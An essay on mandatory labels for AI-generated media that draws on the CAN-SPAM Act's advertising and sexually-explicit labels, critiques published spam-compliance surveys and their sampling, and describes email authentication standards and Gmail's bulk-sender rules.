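# Mandatory labels on AI-generated media, and what compliance with the CAN-SPAM Act predicts for them

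## What CAN-SPAM required senders to mark, and what AI label laws require

Laws in the European Union, China, California and elsewhere now require companies and individuals to mark AI-generated media, so that viewers or their software can tell it from a photograph or a recording. The U.S. Congress set a precedent with the *CAN-SPAM Act of 2003*, which required senders of unsolicited commercial email, whether lawful shops or fraudsters, to identify it as advertising. The Act took effect on 1 January 2004, and surveys soon reported that under 1% of spam complied with it. Does senders' failure to mark most spam show what effect AI label laws will have?

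People who cite the email precedent often confuse three measures. Congress required a general notice that a message was an advertisement and left the wording to the sender. It also required a label with fixed wording for sexually explicit mail. Finally, it asked for a study of requiring "ADV" in the subject line of all commercial email, which never became federal law. Only the label for sexually explicit mail was both binding nationwide and easy for a mail filter to find.

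### The advertising notice

In 2003, Congress estimated that unsolicited commercial email made up over half of all email traffic, up from 7% in 2001, and found that many senders disguised the source of their mail. Section 5(a)(5) of the CAN-SPAM Act requires commercial email to include "clear and conspicuous identification that the message is an advertisement or solicitation", a notice that the recipient can opt out of further mail, and a valid postal address.

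Congress prescribed no wording for the advertising notice. Section 13(b) also bars the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency with the main job of enforcing the Act, from requiring particular words or fixing where in the message the notice goes. The FTC repeated that limit in *Definitions, Implementation, and Reporting Requirements Under the CAN–SPAM Act* (2004), when it asked the public which further rules the Act needed. So one sender could write "This is an advertisement" above the text and another "paid solicitation" below it, and both could comply as long as a reader would notice the words.

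A notice of this kind is a visible label, meaning one that a person can see or hear. Section 5(a)(5) does not require a machine-readable mark, which is a signal that software can read, in or attached to a message or file.

Senders could omit the advertising notice if the recipient had given "affirmative consent" by expressly agreeing to receive the mail, but they still had to include the opt-out notice and postal address. The definition of commercial email excluded transactional mail, such as order confirmations, product recalls, account statements, news of an employee's benefits, and updates the customer had already paid for. Little of the Act applied to those messages beyond the ban on false sender and routing information.

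The consent exemption makes violations hard to count. If a shop emailed the same advertisement without the notice to a subscriber and a stranger, only the stranger's copy was a violation. Anyone counting violations in a collection of messages has to know, or assume, which recipients had agreed to get them.

The FTC could treat a missing notice as an unfair or deceptive practice, and other federal agencies enforced the rule for banks, airlines and a few other industries. State attorneys general and internet access providers could also sue, but for a missing advertising notice they had to show a pattern or practice of violations. A state could claim up to $250 per message, capped at $2 million, and an access provider up to $25, capped at $1 million. A court could triple these caps for wilful offenders. The Act gave recipients no right to sue, and the remedies it gave others are of little use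 until someone identifies the sender.

### The one fixed label

For pornographic spam, section 5(d) required the FTC to prescribe a mark within 120 days, both to inform recipients that the email was pornographic and "to facilitate filtering". The paragraph on the advertising notice does not mention filtering.

The Federal Trade Commission's *Label for Email Messages Containing Sexually Oriented Material* (2004), in force from 19 May 2004, requires the subject line of a commercial email with sexually explicit content to begin with "SEXUALLY-EXPLICIT: " in capitals. The label is exactly 19 characters long, including the hyphen, the colon and the space after it. When first opened, the message may show only the label again, the advertising and opt-out notices, the opt-out mechanism, the postal address, and instructions for reaching the material. The FTC called this an electronic "brown paper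 wrapper". The rule covers written descriptions as well as pictures. Like the advertising notice requirement, it does not apply if the recipient has given prior consent. On the day the rule took effect, the Federal Trade Commission (2004) warned that violators could face imprisonment and fines of up to $250,000 for individuals and $500,000 for organisations.

The 19 characters are specified exactly for a technical reason. The simplest kind of mail filter compares the characters in a subject line with a string the user has stored, and moves or deletes the message if they match. A filter set to match "adults only" would miss "explicit content inside", even though a person understands the two as much the same warning.

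A filter can miss a label even when the sender uses the required words. Malamud (2005) gave the example of the subject line "This is an ADV:" in *Policy-Mandated Labels Such as "Adv:" in Email Subject Headers Considered Ineffective*, a memo for internet engineers. Email standards allow a sender to transmit that line as plain text or encode it as "VGhpcyBpcyBhbiBBRFY6", with a short tag that specifies how to decode it. The reader sees the same subject line either way, but a filter that searches the raw text for "ADV:" misses the encoded one. A filter that decodes the line first still needs to know which words to look for and where. Malamud imagined a lawyer who obeys a labelling law by putting the label near the end of a 998-character subject line, where no mail program will display it, and who then spells it in Hebrew letters when the regulator tells him to move it forward.

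One commenter on the FTC's draft rule had described similar evasion in other countries, where spammers changed character sets to get past filters while technically obeying the law. The final rule therefore requires ASCII, the basic 128-character code for English letters, digits and punctuation. The hyphen makes the string unusual, so a filter is less likely to block email from a campaign group that merely writes about sexually explicit content. The FTC's first draft of the label was 27 characters long, and the agency cut the word "content" because a long label pushes the sender's own subject off a small screen.

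One gap remained because mail programs add "Re:" or "Fw:" to the front of a subject line when someone replies to or forwards a message, which moves the label out of first position. The FTC said that whoever forwards the message should delete the added prefix.

Software can recognise the label only if senders include it. During the rulemaking, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, argued that American spammers would not comply and that foreign ones were out of reach. The Federal Trade Commission replied that a rule's constitutionality cannot depend on the belief that people will disobey it, and that American law does apply to foreign spammers who target American residents. The Commission thus answered the constitutional objection without predicting whether spammers would comply.

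### The "ADV" label that stayed a proposal

Twenty states had gone further than Congress by requiring a label, typically "ADV:", in the subject line of commercial email, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Subject Line Labeling As a Weapon Against Spam* (2005). Colorado passed the first of these laws in 2000, but fourteen date from 2003, so most had only months to operate before CAN-SPAM overrode them on 1 January 2004. The FTC found only one state, California, that had won a case under such a law. The penalty was $2 million, but the complaint alleged many violations besides the missing label.

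Congress replaced the state labels with a request for a report. Section 11(2) gave the FTC 18 months to send Congress either a plan for making commercial email identifiable from its subject line, by "ADV" or something comparable, or an explanation of why it advised against the plan. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine misread this in a note on the new Act, describing it as a requirement that the FTC propose labelling standards. In June 2005 the FTC advised against the label, largely because it expected fraudulent senders to ignore it, and Congress did not adopt one. The U.S. Code as printed in 2025 still contains only the request for a report. Because there was never a federal ADV rule, no figure can show how much spam complied with one.

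The state laws exposed a problem that one national label would have avoided. Malamud wrote a subject line to satisfy Colorado, South Korea and the Florida Bar at once. It read "ADV: @ (Advertisement) legal advertisement", which left no room for a subject. He doubted that labels would work at all, but if governments insisted on them, he wanted the label in a dedicated header field, where it would not take space from words meant for people.

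### What AI label laws ask for

AI label laws also use visible labels and machine-readable marks. A visible label might be a caption or a logo on the picture. A machine-readable mark might be metadata (information stored in the file alongside the picture) or a watermark (a signal embedded in the picture that a matching detector can find).

A legislature can place the duty to label on any of three parties. The provider is the company that supplies the AI system. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses it to make and publish media. The platform is the service, such as a social network or video site, where people upload and view media. In email law, the rough counterpart to the platform was the internet access provider. CAN-SPAM left access providers free to refuse mail and allowed them to sue, but did not require them to label anything.

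The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides labelling duties between the providers of AI systems and the deployers who use them. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) describes the two main rules. Article 50(2) requires providers to ensure that their systems' outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose that a deep fake is artificial. The Act defines a deep fake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Both rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

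These two rules leave out some parties. A developer who releases only a model, without an app or website around it, has no marking duty under Article 50, but whoever builds a system on that model does, even under a free licence. Rijsbosch and colleagues also read the Act as placing no duty on end-users who merely interact with a system. Neither rule is addressed to platforms, although they strongly affect which marks survive, since social networks often strip metadata from images on upload.

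The EU's wording requirements are closer to the CAN-SPAM advertising notice than to the 19 characters. Article 50(2) requires marks that software can read, made with technical solutions that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", but it names no single format. A detector built for one company's watermark may therefore find nothing in another company's marked image, much as a filter set to "ADV:" would miss "paid solicitation". The deep-fake rule requires disclosure in a "clear and distinguishable manner" but does not specify the words. Rijsbosch and colleagues interpret it as requiring a notice inside the image, because a caption on a website is lost when someone copies the picture elsewhere.

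| Duty | Who marks | What they mark | Who can read the mark | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAN-SPAM advertising notice | Sender | Commercial email sent without the recipient's prior consent | People; filters have no fixed string to match | FTC and other federal agencies, state attorneys general, internet access providers |
| CAN-SPAM adult label | Sender | Sexually explicit commercial email sent without prior consent | People and mail filters | The same, plus criminal prosecutors |
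| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Provider | Output of generative AI systems | Software with the right detector or metadata reader | EU and national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Deployer | Deep fakes | People | EU and national authorities |

The record of compliance with CAN-SPAM bears most directly on the deployer's duty. A deployer who publishes a deep fake has to decide to label it, just as a spammer had to decide to type the notice, and the people with the most to hide have the least reason to do so. The email record is harder to apply to the provider's duty, because it is unclear how many parties that duty has to reach. CAN-SPAM bound anyone who could send an advertisement by email. Far fewer companies supply image and video generators, but the number may not stay small once it includes everyone who builds an app on a freely available model.

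Marking need not take a decision each time, because a provider can build the mark into its software so that every picture carries one whether or not the user cares. This leaves open whether the user can remove the mark and whether anyone would notice.

Enforcement also depends on finding whoever left the mark out. Missouri brought two cases under its spam law and could not serve papers on the defendants in either. A company that sells an image generator to the public has customers and usually an address, but an anonymous account that posts the picture may have neither.

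## How many messages complied with CAN-SPAM, and what the figures counted

The claim that under 1% of spam complied with CAN-SPAM comes from companies that sold spam filters, chiefly MX Logic of Denver. Its staff sampled spam each week and looked for some of the features the Act required. They found compliance below 1% in some months and as high as 7% in others. People who sampled mail from known companies, or from ordinary inboxes, found much higher rates. None of the reported checklists includes the advertising notice, the part of the Act most like an AI label.

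### Where "under 1%" comes from

MX Logic first checked just over 1,000 unsolicited commercial emails from the first week of January 2004. Three complied, according to The Register, a technology news site. With that sample size, the true rate could plausibly have been between about 0.06% and 0.9%. The timing is a bigger problem than the sample size, because President Bush had signed the Act only on 16 December 2003. Scott Chasin, MX Logic's chief technology officer, said companies seemed to be allowing themselves an unofficial grace period. He also said the failing messages appeared to come from all types of companies, not only rogue spammers.

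Two other filter companies published counts in the same two weeks. Commtouch, in California, found that fewer than 1% of bulk messages met the Act's requirements, according to eWeek's *CAN-SPAM Misses Mark* (2004). Audiotrieve, in Massachusetts, found that 102 of 1,000 messages complied, about 34 times MX Logic's rate. It collected the messages through honeypot accounts, which are email addresses set up to attract spam. Its count appears in *Is the CAN-SPAM Law Working?* (2005), a repost of a January 2004 news report.

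Starting in mid-January, MX Logic randomly sampled 10,000 messages a week from the mail it had filtered out as spam for about 900 corporate customers. Route Fifty's *Spammers continue to ignore Can-Spam law* reported that under 3% of the first 40,000 complied with the Act. Neowin's *CAN-SPAM Big Bust* gives a rate of about 3% through April, 1% in May and June, and 0.54% in July. Government Technology's *Compliance With CAN SPAM Act Increased to 6 Percent in November* reported a rise to 4% in October and 6% in November. The rate reached 7% in December, and InternetNews' *CAN-SPAM in Effect?* (2005) put compliance for the whole year at 3%.

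The rate fell again after that. Davis (2005), in *Can Spam Compliance Down In August*, reported 4% compliance for the first seven months of 2005 and 3% for August. The business magazine CFO reported 2% to 5% for 2005 and less than 1% throughout 2006. "Under 1%" is therefore accurate for the first week of 2004, for July 2004 and for all of 2006, but too low for most of the months between. Commtouch's figure also rose, to 3% in March 2004 and 5% in April, according to InternetNews' *The Deadly Duo* (2004).

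A more exact figure, 0.27% for October 2006, is plausible because it fits MX Logic's series, but it is harder to trace. InformationWeek's *Can-Spam Law 'Big Disappointment'*, which reported the company's results near the end of that year, gives no number for October. It reports only that compliance never reached 1% in 2006, and CFO reports the same, so "under 1%" is the safer figure to cite.

Chance explains little of the change from month to month. If the true rate were 3%, a random sample of 10,000 messages would usually give a figure within about a third of a percentage point of it. Changes in the mix of senders could explain much more. By late 2006, spammers were sending much of their mail through networks of hijacked home computers, and InformationWeek cites an estimate by IronPort, a rival of MX Logic, that spam doubled in the year to October. If the number of compliant messages stays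 the same while the rest doubles, the compliance rate falls by about half, even if no sender complies less than before.

### What the surveys checked

In its first two surveys, MX Logic checked for a working opt-out and a valid postal address. By the spring of 2004 it was also checking whether the subject line matched the message. InternetNews reported that 12% of spam then met all the other requirements. MX Logic's overall compliance rate was about 3% at the time, so about three quarters of those messages failed the subject-line test. In 2005, according to Davis, the company checked the subject line, the unsubscribe method, and the "sexually explicit" tag on pornographic mail. Davis does not mention the postal address, so the company's figures for different years may rest on different tests.

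Commtouch reported that 80% of spam lacked a valid return address and that over 40% had a subject line unrelated to the text. Audiotrieve said the 102 messages it counted as compliant contained all the information the Act required, and the other 898 all lacked a physical address. Checking only for a physical address would therefore have given the same result.

None of these descriptions mentions an advertising notice, and *Is the CAN-SPAM Law Working?* even omits it from a list of what the Act required. A spammer might write "This is an advertisement" but give no address, or give an address but no notice. The surveys therefore set no upper limit on how many messages carried the notice. They do set one on full compliance, because the share of messages that met every requirement cannot be higher than the share that met the two or three the companies checked.

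Checking only what is visible in a message can also make compliance look too high. Chasin pointed out that a postal address in spam might belong to the bulk-mailing company and not to the business whose product it advertised. eWeek noted that well-made phishing messages, which imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords, met nearly all the visible requirements, including the postal address. According to LinuxSecurity's *spam travels into gray area*, SurfControl, a British filter company, saw some spammers adjusting their messages to look compliant. SurfControl estimated that 19 out of 20 spammers were ignoring the law completely.

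All these companies sold spam filters, so a law that failed to reduce spam helped their sales. Their counts could still be right, but they chose the definitions and samples themselves, and none had a reason to look for advertisers who complied.

### How often senders used a fixed label

The best evidence about labels themselves comes from counts of fixed wording such as "ADV" or "SEXUALLY-EXPLICIT:". The FTC's *False Claims in Spam* (2003) reports that 2% of about 1,000 messages had "ADV" in the subject line. The public had forwarded about 450 of the messages to the agency, about 450 had reached undercover accounts whose addresses FTC staff had posted around the internet, and about 100 came from the staff's own inboxes. Most dated from the second half of 2002, over a year before CAN-SPAM took effect.

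Many of the messages in the study did not legally need the label, so the 2% is not a compliance rate, though it is often taken for one. Only Colorado, Kansas, Minnesota, South Dakota and Utah had labelling laws in force when the study came out, according to the Federal Trade Commission's later report on subject-line labels. About one in twenty Americans lived in those states. The study did not sort messages by the recipient's state, so we cannot tell from it what share of the mail covered by those laws had the label. Senders also had trouble sorting their mail by state, since an email address does not reveal where its owner lives. To be sure of obeying Colorado's law, a marketer would have had to label mail to the whole country. Since only 2% of the messages had the label, very few marketers did this.

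Filters could have distorted this count by removing labelled messages before anyone saw them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that many internet providers, large and small, had chosen not to filter on "ADV". Of those it interviewed, only United Online definitely had. The low count therefore probably reflects senders' behaviour rather than filtering. The FTC acknowledged other biases in the sample. People who forward spam to a regulator may be unusually annoyed by it, and some marketers do not collect addresses from web pages.

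British law also required unsolicited email to be clearly identifiable as such on arrival, and an "ADV:" prefix would have been enough. A parliamentary group reported in 2003 that most unsolicited email sent within the country did not comply, even when it came from organisations that otherwise regarded themselves as law-abiding. The group gave no percentage, but its finding suggests that criminals are not the only senders who leave labels off.

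South Korea revised its labeling rule twice. A 2001 law required the Korean equivalent of "ADV" in the subject line. Many spammers then broke up the label with extra characters, as in "A*D*V*", which defeats simple filters. The legislature banned such alterations in 2002 and added a second label for adult material. Later that year, because the amount of spam had not fallen, it also required an "@" sign in the subject line. The Federal Trade Commission knew of no study on whether the "@" sign worked.

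Japan's law of April 2002 required five Japanese characters and a star, together meaning "unsolicited email advertisement". Government data suggested that the volume of spam did not fall afterwards. Neither country's record includes a compliance rate, and the volume of spam is a poor substitute for one because senders could in principle label every advertisement while sending more than before.

Senders used the American label for sexually explicit mail more often than one would expect from the overall compliance figures. Soon after the label took effect in May 2004, Techdirt's *Washed Up Or Not, Porn Spammers Are Ignoring New Rules* (2004) described a study in which many senders used the label or a misspelling of it but broke most of the Act's other rules. Pornographic spam kept growing. According to MediaPost's *Porn Spammers Ignore New Rule* (2004), one filter company counted about 2 million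 messages in 40 hours, and about 2.5 million in 40 hours a week later.

*Compliance with the CAN-SPAM act of 2003* (Grimes, 2007), a study in the computing journal *Communications of the ACM*, measured how often sexually explicit messages were labelled. In June 2004, the first full month of the rule, 9 of the 44 such messages in the sample (20%) had the label. Only 3 met the study's other tests, so these senders were more willing to add a label than to supply an honest subject line, an address and a working opt-out. With so few messages, the true labelling rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 35%. A second sample in 2006 contained only nine sexually explicit messages, one of them labelled, which is too few to show whether use of the label had declined.

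### Mail from ordinary inboxes and known companies

Grimes's main sample also shows how much a compliance rate depends on which messages the researcher counts. For 2004, Grimes drew 1,133 messages at random from about 4,800 that had reached five accounts: a university account, a personal one and three new Yahoo accounts. The 2006 sample had 801 messages, from over 1,900 that reached the university and personal accounts between 10 September and 10 October. Grimes left out foreign-language mail, blank messages, same-day duplicates and obvious frauds such as phishing, reasoning that a fraud is not an attempt to sell anything.

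Grimes checked whether each remaining message had a subject line that revealed what was for sale, the advertiser's physical address, and an opt-out that worked when tested. The number of messages that met all three requirements fell from 162 (14.3%) in 2004 to 46 (5.7%) in 2006. The share with a physical address fell from 33.8% to 10.4%, and the share with a working opt-out fell from 35.5% to 11.5%.

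MX Logic's compliance rate was about 1% in June 2004 and under 1% throughout 2006. Grimes's rate was about 14 times as high in the first period and over five times as high in the second. Grimes's subject-line test was stricter than the Act, which bans misleading subject lines but not vague ones. A message headed "out?" failed the test but may not have broken the law. Grimes also failed messages that gave a post office box. Because these strict tests could only lower Grimes's rates, the rates were most likely higher because Grimes left out frauds and duplicates and started with people's inboxes instead of messages a filter had rejected.

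Compliance also varied with what the advertisers were selling. Online pharmacies sent 179 of the 2004 messages, and only one of those passed. Without them, the 2004 rate would have been about 17%. The fall between 2004 and 2006 may be partly due to the change of accounts, because the second sample didn't include the three Yahoo addresses. But MX Logic also recorded lower compliance in 2006 than in most of 2004, so compliance probably did fall.

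In January and February 2004, the market research firm Jupiter Research used dummy accounts to track email from 55 well-known advertisers in finance, media, retail and travel. MediaPost's *Can-Spam Has Yet To Seal Lid On Spam Problem* reported that 96% of the messages had a working opt-out and 73% gave a postal address, while MX Logic found under 3% compliance in the same weeks. But nearly a quarter of the advertisers Jupiter tracked kept sending offers to people who had unsubscribed, and 16% did so after the ten business days the law allowed.

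Press accounts differ on how many of those messages complied fully. MediaPost wrote that one-third did not. Sturdevant (2004), in *CAN-SPAM Compliance is Elusive*, wrote that 64% of marketing offers from U.S. companies failed the law's requirements. MediaPost also gave a figure of 64%, but for messages with a street address rather than a post office box. If 64% of all the messages had a street address and 9% had a box, that accounts for the 73% with any address, and the 36% without a street address is close to MediaPost's "one-third". Sturdevant may therefore have reported the share that passed as the share that failed. MediaPost's figure looks more likely, but only Jupiter's own report could show which is right.

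Arial Software, which made email-marketing software, found lower compliance in a larger group. In the first half of 2004 it signed up for newsletters from 1,057 organisations, including many Fortune 500 companies. Its *2004 B2C CAN-SPAM Compliance Audit* (2004) concluded that only one-third sent compliant email. About half provided no unsubscribe link, and 45% did not clearly identify the source. Yet Arial judged that only three of the organisations were spamming, by which it meant sending a high volume of commercial email with an unsubscribe function that did not work.

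Holland (2004), in *CAN-SPAM Violaters are Spammers?*, adds that 36% of the organisations sent nothing in the six months. If the compliant third was counted out of all 1,057, about half of those that sent email complied. Either way, many ordinary companies were breaking the Act months after it took effect. They were easy to find, and most could have complied by adding a link and a line of text.

The newsletters needed no advertising notice because Arial had asked for them. The audit therefore measured how companies handled opt-outs and identified themselves, but not whether they would have complied with a labeling requirement. Grimes listed the notice among the Act's requirements but did not test for it.

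| Survey | Messages or senders sampled | What it checked | Share that complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| MX Logic, first week of January 2004 | Just over 1,000 unsolicited commercial emails | Opt-out, postal address | 0.3% |
| Audiotrieve, January 2004 | 1,000 messages to honeypot accounts | "All" required information; every failure lacked an address | 10.2% |
| MX Logic, weekly, 2004 | 10,000 messages a week that its filter had caught | Opt-out and address at first; later also the subject line | 0.54% to 7% by month; 3% for the year |
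| Jupiter Research, January and February 2004 | Email from 55 well-known advertisers | Opt-out, postal address, handling of unsubscribe requests | About two-thirds, by MediaPost's account |
| Arial Software, first half of 2004 | Newsletters from 1,057 organisations | Unsubscribe link, clear identification of the source | One-third of organisations |
| Grimes, June 2004 | 1,133 messages from five inboxes | Subject line, physical address, working opt-out | 14.3% |
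| Grimes, September and October 2006 | 801 messages from two inboxes | The same | 5.7% |

### How a spam filter lowers the rate

Differences in sampling could explain much of the gap between these results, even if every survey counted correctly. Spam filters are meant to let lawful marketing through and catch everything else, so a sample of what they catch contains few of the senders most likely to comply.

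An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose a mail provider receives 1,000 advertising messages, 300 from lawful marketers, who comply 90% of the time, and 700 from spammers, who comply 0.5% of the time. The provider's filter catches 95% of the spammers' messages and 5% of the marketers', whether or not a message complies.

| | Marketers | Spammers | Total | Compliance rate |
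|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that arrive | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | |
| Of these, compliant | 270 | 3.5 | 273.5 | 27% |
| Messages the filter catches | 15 | 665 | 680 | |
| Of these, compliant | 13.5 | 3.3 | 16.8 | 2.5% |

Of all the mail that arrived, 27% complied, but a sample of only the mail the filter caught would show about 2.5%, close to MX Logic's figure for 2004. Four out of five compliant messages in that sample come from lawful marketers. If the filter catches only 1% of the marketers' mail, the sample's compliance rate drops to 0.9%, and if it catches 15%, the rate rises to about 6%. A change in the filter alone could therefore produce most of the range MX Logic reported in 2004. The rise from 0.54% in July to 7% in December might mean that spammers had started adding addresses and opt-outs, or that the filter had begun to catch more newsletters.

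A sample of filtered mail is also a poor guide to how lawful marketers behave, because even a large change in their compliance changes the sample's overall rate only slightly. If only a third of their messages comply, as with the organisations in Arial's audit, the compliance rate for all arriving mail falls from 27% to about 10%, while the rate in the filtered sample falls from 2.5% to 1.2%.

Counting messages also gives the most weight to whoever sends the most. Suppose that 100 companies sent the marketers' 300 messages and five spammers sent the other 700. If 90 of the companies obeyed the law and none of the spammers reliably did, 86% of the senders obeyed it, but only 27% of the messages complied. Press reports misdescribed what MX Logic had counted. Davis wrote that 3% of "marketers who sent unsolicited e-mails" appeared to comply, although MX Logic had not counted marketers. CFO applied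 MX Logic's 7% to "commercial emails" in general, although the company had not counted all commercial email.

Its series is still good evidence that the people who sent most spam ignored the Act. Nearly all the messages its filter caught lacked features that would have been very easy to include, both in the first week after the law took effect and three years later. But the series cannot show what share of advertisers obeyed the law, or how many messages were identified as advertisements.

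## The case against label laws: only the honest comply, so genuine sources should prove who they are

When the FTC advised Congress against the "ADV" label in June 2005, its majority expected honest marketers to add the label and fraudsters to leave it off. The majority wanted the industry to develop ways for senders to prove where a message came from. Some opponents of AI label laws now similarly propose that people who publish genuine photographs and recordings should prove the origin of this media, because people who publish fakes will not admit to it.

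### Why the FTC expected the label to fail

The Federal Trade Commission interviewed thirty people from nineteen organisations. It also ordered nine internet providers, which held over 60% of the consumer email market, to hand over data on their filters, the spam reaching their servers and their tests of authentication. Staff contacted the attorney general's office in all twenty states that had passed labelling laws, and read 104 public comments. Forty of the 47 comments from industry opposed any subject-line label, while over half of the 57 from individuals generally supported one.

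This is good evidence about filters but weaker evidence about how spammers would react to a federal label. The FTC knew of no study of how well the state labels had worked, and relied on the states' short experience, reports from abroad, and the opinions of its interviewees, only about five of whom came from consumer or privacy groups. Marketers also had a reason to oppose a label, because it would make their mail easier to delete.

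The majority argued that the senders of the worst email have little reason to label it. The FTC's report used the word "spam" only for fraudulent or deceptive messages, which typically have forged sender information. Their senders already break the CAN-SPAM Act and often other laws, so omitting an "ADV" label adds little to their legal risk, while including it would help filters delete the message. An AOL representative told the agency that such people were not going to follow an ADV rule.

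If only lawful marketers use the label, a filter that deletes labeled mail removes their messages and leaves the spam. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 advertising messages come from lawful marketers, who label 90% of them, and 700 come from spammers, who label 0.5%. A user who deletes everything with a label removes 270 of the marketers' messages and three or four of the spammers'. Spam's share of the user's advertising mail rises from 70% to 96%. But this harm occurs only if someone chooses to filter that way, and most of the providers the FTC asked had ignored the state labels.

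Email providers also had better tools than labels. They refused connections from addresses with a history of spam, kept lists of approved bulk mailers, and used customers' complaints to train filters that estimate how likely a message is to be spam from its words. Microsoft said in June 2004 that it was blocking 95% of the spam sent to Hotmail, and AOL said its customers reported 75% less spam in their inboxes that year. These are the companies' own figures, but providers had little to gain from the cruder test of checking for a label. A label in the subject line also arrives with the rest of the message, so the provider has already paid to receive the mail by the time it can read the label.

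A label would not help catch anyone either. Investigators could easily see that a message broke the law, since most spam broke several of the Act's rules, but they had trouble finding the sender. A missing label would give prosecutors one more charge after they had found the spammer. The majority thought this charge would matter mainly against generally law-abiding companies that were easy to find and had failed to label their mail.

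The FTC approved the report by four votes to one. Jon Leibowitz, who dissented, thought Congress had wanted the label mainly to make lawful advertising easier to sort.

"Only the honest comply" is a fair summary of the argument, but it oversimplifies what senders did. The compliance record supports the majority's prediction about fraudsters better than its prediction about honest companies. The British parliamentary group reported that even organisations that saw themselves as law-abiding mostly left their email unlabelled. Some of the pornographic spammers in Grimes's sample used the required label, though they failed the study's other tests.

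The law professor Eric Goldman agreed with the FTC's advice but not with its reasoning. *FTC Votes Against Mandatory Spam Labeling* argues that if a disclosure is worth having, the government should require it and enforce it, even if some people break the law. Goldman objected instead that the label is imprecise, an objection that would hold even if every spammer complied. People tend to distrust advertising as a class, so a reader who sees "ADV" may throw away an offer he would have wanted.

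### How email authentication works

The FTC's preferred alternative was sender authentication, which is technical proof that a message came from the internet domain it names. Email needs this because each message has two sender addresses, and the basic protocol checks neither. Mail servers exchange the "envelope" address when they transfer the message, and the reader sees the "From" address. A fraudster can write support@bank.example in both.

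Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026), in *From Matrix to Metrics*, describe the three standards that now deal with this problem.

With the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the bank lists the servers that may send its mail in the domain name system, the internet's public directory of domains. When a message arrives, the receiving server checks whether the sending server's numerical address is on the list for the domain in the envelope address. If the fraudster uses the bank's domain there, the check fails because his server is not on the bank's list. But he can put his own domain in the envelope, pass SPF, and still show the reader the bank's address.

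With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), a bank's server adds a digital signature to each message. The receiving server can verify that nobody has changed the text or the visible sender address in transit. If a message has no signature, the receiver cannot tell whether it is a forgery or the bank does not sign its mail.

Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC) closes both gaps. The receiving server checks whether the domain in the visible "From" address matches one that passed SPF or DKIM. If neither matches, the server looks up what the bank has asked receivers to do. "None" means deliver the message as usual, "quarantine" means treat it as spam, and "reject" means refuse it. The bank can also ask for reports of failed checks, which may alert it to a phishing campaign in its name.

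Even when email authentication works perfectly, it proves only which domain a message came from. The FTC explained in 2005 that a check on mail from abc@ftc.gov could confirm "ftc.gov" but not "abc".

Domain owners were slow to adopt the standards. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) reports that 0.5% of the million most popular domains had a DMARC record in 2014, and 5.1% had one in 2018. Länge and colleagues scanned the top 100,000 domains every day from April to December 2025 and found that the share rose from 55.6% to 58.4%. In April, about half of the valid records let some or all forged mail be delivered as usual. Only 13.1% of all the domains scanned had the setting the researchers recommend, which has receivers reject and report every forgery. By December, that share had risen to 14.8%.

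Adoption went much faster where a government required it. In 2017 the U.S. government ordered its civilian agencies to adopt all three standards and to move to "reject". According to *The Coverage Gap* (2026), DMARC adoption among those agencies rose from about 14% when the order came out to over 91% eighteen months later. Unlike email senders in general, the agencies were few, easy to list and answerable to the government that gave the order.

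### What Google's and Yahoo's rules achieved

Mailbox providers could pressure everyone else. In 2022 Google began requiring some form of authentication for all mail to Gmail, and the number of unauthenticated messages users received fell by 75%, according to *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023). Kumaran, a Gmail product manager, then announced stricter rules for bulk senders from February 2024. Yahoo introduced similar rules at about the same time, and Microsoft followed in May 2025.

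Google's rules cover anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within a day. A sender who reaches that number once permanently counts as a bulk sender. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, bulk senders' main duties are to pass both SPF and DKIM authentication, match at least one of them to the visible "From" domain, publish a DMARC record (whose policy can be "none"), offer one-click unsubscribing in marketing mail, and keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%. Google can delay mail that fails authentication, reject it, or send it to the spam folder, and it stepped up enforcement in November 2025.

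Google later said that unauthenticated mail to Gmail users had fallen by 65%, with 265 billion fewer such messages in 2024, and that 50% more bulk senders were following good security practice. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports these figures. Valimail sells authentication services, so it has an interest in reporting success, but it also saw 2.5 million domains add authentication records in the first sixty days of 2024. If the 65% and the 265 billion cover the same period, about 140 billion unauthenticated messages still arrived.

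These numbers show that senders authenticated more of their mail, but they don't measure how much less fraud reached people. Google reported that users saw 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year before, but its *Email scams surge over the holiday* credits new Gmail security features in general, so the sender rules may explain only part of the drop.

The rules spread quickly because Google can enforce them without finding the sender. The FTC had to identify a spammer, sue him and collect a penalty, but Google can refuse a message when it arrives, even one from an anonymous sender abroad. A lawful company also loses customers if its mail bounces, which gives it a stronger reason to comply than a remote chance of a lawsuit.

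Some honest senders lose mail even when they authenticate it correctly. Hager and Petrlic (2026) found that receivers sometimes reject such messages because the domain name system fails during the check.

### Spammers can authenticate too

Spammers adopted email authentication early. MX Logic examined more than 1.2 million spam messages in the last week of January 2005. FM Link's *MX Logic reports 13 percent of spam messages use email authentication schemes* (2005) reports that 13% came with a published record for SPF or for Sender ID, a related scheme, down from 16% in September 2004. MX Logic also found that only about 5% of spam complied with the CAN-SPAM Act that January.

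The 13% may overstate how many spammers had authenticated their mail, because MX Logic counted published records, not messages that passed a check. If a spammer forged the address of a company that had an SPF record, the message could count towards the 13% even though it would have failed SPF. But a spammer can also register a domain and publish a truthful record for it. Someone who owns bank-example-login.example can pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC on every message, because the mail does come from that domain.

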